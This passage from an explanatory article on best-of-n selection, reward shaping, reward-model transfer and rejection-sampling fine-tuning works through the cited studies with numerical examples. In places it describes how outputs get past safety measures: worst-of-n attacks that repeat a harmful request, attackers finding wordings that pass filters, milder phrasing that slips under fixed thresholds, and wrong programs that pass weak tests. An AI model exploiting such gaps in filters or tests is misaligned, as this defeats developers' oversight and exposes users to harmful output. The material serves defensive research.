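It isn't obvious why single-answer accuracy should fall at all. On any one problem, raising p improves the chance of success with one attempt and with many. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that the conflict comes from averaging over problems. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is

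k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 8, the slope is 5.6 on a problem the model solves 5% of the time and less than one millionth on a problem it solves 90% of the time. Training for eight attempts therefore gives almost no weight to the second problem.

The model uses the same weights for both problems, so an update that helps with one can hurt the other. Suppose an update raises success on the hard problem from 5% to 6% and lowers it on the easy one from 90% to 87%. Average single-answer accuracy falls by one percentage point, but average success within eight attempts rises by 2.7 points, because the easy problem is still almost certain to be solved at least once.

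Barakat and colleagues call this *negative prompt interference*. They prove that a small update can raise success within k attempts but lower single-answer accuracy when the hard problems that get extra weight interfere strongly enough with the rest. This matters even for systems that usually draw several answers, because some prompts have no reliable checker and some users can't wait for eight attempts.

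Training a model for best-of-N selection doesn't always lower its single-answer accuracy. When Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to do well under best-of-32, its single-answer accuracy on competition maths also rose, from 22% to 26%. They suggest that training on selected answers led the model to explore more solutions and find better ones. In Barakat and colleagues' terms, training on the hard problems may have improved performance on the others instead of interfering with it.

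In Chow and colleagues' coding test, ordinary reinforcement learning and training the model to succeed within several attempts had opposite effects on variety. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the model's success rate within 16 attempts from 61.6% to 59.8%, while training for several attempts raised it to 67.1%.

### Changing the reward to suit the selection step

For open-ended answers, Balashankar and colleagues train a model so that its best answer out of n beats the original model's best out of n, subject to the usual KL penalty. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can reach the optimum for any selection step if the developer first transforms the reward correctly. The correct transformation depends on the selection step and is generally hard to compute, so they use an approximation.

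Their method first replaces each score with its percentile, u, among 100 answers from the original model to the same prompt. Without selection, u is the optimal reward for win rate. For best-of-4, a reward of e^(10u) worked much better in their calculations and came close to the optimum. Under this reward, a median answer gets 0.7% of the maximum and an answer at the 90th percentile gets 37%. Improving a mediocre answer therefore adds little reward, and best-of-4 would usually discard that answer anyway.

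The opposite transformation helps defend against *worst-of-n* attacks, in which someone tries a harmful request many times and keeps the worst reply. A reward of −e^(−10u) changes steeply among the lowest-ranked answers and hardly at all among the rest, so training focuses on removing the worst ones.

In tests with PaLM 2, an older Google model, the transformed rewards raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries over the best existing method. The gain against worst-of-4 attacks was up to 5%. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers, and it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. Models trained with the best-of-4 reward also beat the older methods at n = 2 and n = 32, so a moderate error in predicting n may not matter much.

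Training a model to give more varied answers helps only if the scorer can identify the better ones. For example, one model's answers might have an average quality of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a second model's average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect scorer, best-of-16 gives 1.38 for the first model and 1.77 for the second. If the scorer's correlation with quality is only 0.5, the first model does better, at 0.94 to 0.88. Chow and colleagues saw a similar effect with temperature: higher temperatures helped when a perfect checker chose among many answers, but lower temperatures generally gave better results with a learned scorer.

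In their results, the method that trained with the scorer used in deployment also did substantially better under best-of-n than methods that trained with the true reward. A developer who later replaces that scorer, even with a more accurate one, may lose part of that gain because the model was trained with the old scorer.

### Scorers for selection and scorers for training

A reward model that chooses well among finished answers can still be a poor guide for training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in both roles in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In most of its tests, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four.

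One study scored 113 reward models on a benchmark and used each to choose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's average score on the first benchmark and the accuracy of the answers it chose was 0.87. The score is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models. But the sample covered a wide range of quality, and a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, so the score is less useful for choosing between two good reward models.

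The team then trained the same Tulu model with reinforcement learning, using 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preferences. Once a reward model reached a modest benchmark score, a higher score made almost no difference to the trained model's average.

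A mismatch between the reward model and the model being trained made a large difference. Reward models built from Meta's Llama Instruct models often failed to improve Tulu, even when they had top benchmark scores. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model, so different later training seems to have been enough to cause the problem. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead of using the finished reward model.

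The difference may arise partly because best-of-n compares answers from a fixed model, while training keeps changing the answers that the reward model scores. The reward model's errors on new kinds of answer then affect the next update. Training also depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) found a similar split. The researchers used expert examples, without a checker, to train reward models to recognise good reasoning. They used these reward models both to train language models and to choose among 16 solutions. *Sparse* rewards rated only the end of a solution, while *dense* rewards rated every token.

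On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy when trained with sparse rewards, 70.1% when trained to imitate expert examples, and 38.4% when trained with dense rewards. The researchers think that dense rewards add up many small errors and give the model a noisy signal. Yet using the same dense reward to select outputs raised the accuracy of the model trained with dense rewards from 38.4% to 55.7%.

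Selection improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and type of reward. Those figures overstate how well the weaker rewards select, because each reward chose among answers from the model it had trained, and a bad model leaves more room for improvement. In a fairer test, which used one shared set of Qwen2.5-7B answers per task, reward models built on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B improved accuracy in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. A reward model from another model family can therefore work for selection, although Malik and colleagues' results suggest that using it for training would be riskier.

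### A new model behind an old filter

Developers often update a model without changing the filter, or change the filter without retraining the model. A threshold that worked for one version can then flag too much or too little of the next version's output.

A filter's error rates can rise when a new model replaces the old one, even if the filter stays the same. Suppose a classifier's scores for the old model's harmless replies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of them. If the new model writes more technical detail and this raises its harmless replies' scores by 0.3 on average, the false-positive rate more than doubles to 2.1%. The new model may also phrase harmful replies more mildly. If their average score falls from 4 to 3.5, the share that the filter misses rises from 5% to 12%. Both changes can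 happen together.

A fixed quality threshold can become less selective when the model improves. Suppose a system redraws until an answer scores above 1, which 16% of the old model's answers do. If a new model's answers score one point higher on average, half of them pass, and the system needs two draws on average instead of about six. Best-of-n with a fixed n doesn't have this problem because it depends on how answers rank against each other. Its effect on quality can still change if the new model's answers expose different errors in the scorer.

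Even with a single reward model, the same raw score can rank high among answers to one prompt and low among answers to another. Balashankar and colleagues plotted a helpfulness reward model's scores for 100 answers to each of ten prompts. On most prompts, an answer's score did not match its percentile well, and the size of the mismatch varied by prompt. A fixed threshold could therefore pass nearly every answer to one prompt and almost none to another. Using percentiles avoids this but requires generating extra answers to every prompt. Percentiles also work better for filtering on quality than on safety, because a rule that blocks the lowest-ranked 1% of answers would block some even when all of them are harmless.

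Developers generally have to retrain a probe after a model update, because the probe reads the model's activations and new weights can change what those activations represent. A classifier that reads text can still run after an update, though its threshold may be wrong.

A classifier's false-positive rate may also change quickly when a product attracts a new kind of user, because the rate depends on the kind of requests the classifier receives. Some people learn to avoid words that trigger refusals, and attackers look for wordings that pass. Developers can retune a filter after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's, but they need recent labelled examples to do it well. Running the new model on a fixed set of harmless prompts before release would catch changes caused by the model, but not those caused by users.

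### Training the next model on selected answers

Selected answers often become training data. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, a model generates several answers to each prompt, a scorer or checker selects the good ones, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Chow and colleagues mention two well-known versions, STaR and ReST-EM, which repeat the process over several rounds. Fine-tuning this way saves computation later, because a model that has learned to imitate the answers that best-of-16 selects can give similar answers with one draw.

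This training also makes the selector's preferences part of the model, so turning off best-of-n doesn't restore the original distribution of answers the way it would in an ordinary system.

Best-of-n selection compounds quickly when each round's selected answers are used to train the next model. Let F be the share of the original model's answers that score below some level. The best of n answers scores below that level only if all n do, which has probability F^n. If the next model imitates the selected answers perfectly, F^n becomes its share of answers below that level. Another round of best-of-n gives (F^n)^n, or F^(n²). Two rounds with n = 16 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-256, and three to one round of best-of-4,096.

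| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 256 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.32 |

The calculation also applies to a developer who trains on the winners once and then leaves best-of-16 running in the product, so overoptimisation can begin even though no one draws more than 16 answers. With the earlier faulty scorer, which gives large random bonuses to 1% of answers, average quality would be 1.50 after one round and 0.22 after two. Real models imitate imperfectly, so the actual change could be smaller, or training could introduce new errors.

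A pass-or-fail filter doesn't compound like this. In the earlier example of weak tests, 37% of the programs passed, and 81% of those were correct. A model that learned to imitate the passing programs perfectly would write only passing programs, but 19% would still be wrong. The tests would reject nothing in the next round, so more training would not help. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would see it rise from 37% to 100% and might think the problem was solved.

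Rejection sampling can also fill the training data with easy problems. If the developer makes 16 attempts at each problem and keeps every correct solution, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 14 solutions, while one that it solves 5% of the time contributes fewer than one on average. Chen and colleagues cite Tong and others, who found this imbalance in practice and got better results by training more on difficult problems. The imbalance may also make the model overconfident, as further training on easy problems did in Chen and colleagues' own experiment. Limiting the number of solutions per problem would reduce the imbalance but couldn't supply solutions to problems the model never solves.

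In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied repeatedly choosing among a model's outputs and training the next model on the choices. They proved that if the choices follow a reward model, the average reward moves toward its maximum, even though training never uses the scores directly. In small experiments, including some with images, the process also amplified the reward model's biases. They found that adding real data in every round can keep the process stable.

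In the earlier example with two kinds of answer, adding fresh data keeps B from disappearing. The original model gives B 40% of the time, and every A scores slightly higher than every B. Training only on best-of-4 winners cuts B's share to 2.6% after one round and to less than one in a million after two. If a quarter of each round's training data instead comes from a fresh source in which B still makes up 40%, B's share settles at about 10%. If half does, it settles at about 20%. The fresh data has to come from outside the process, because a new sample of the current model's answers would already contain fewer Bs.
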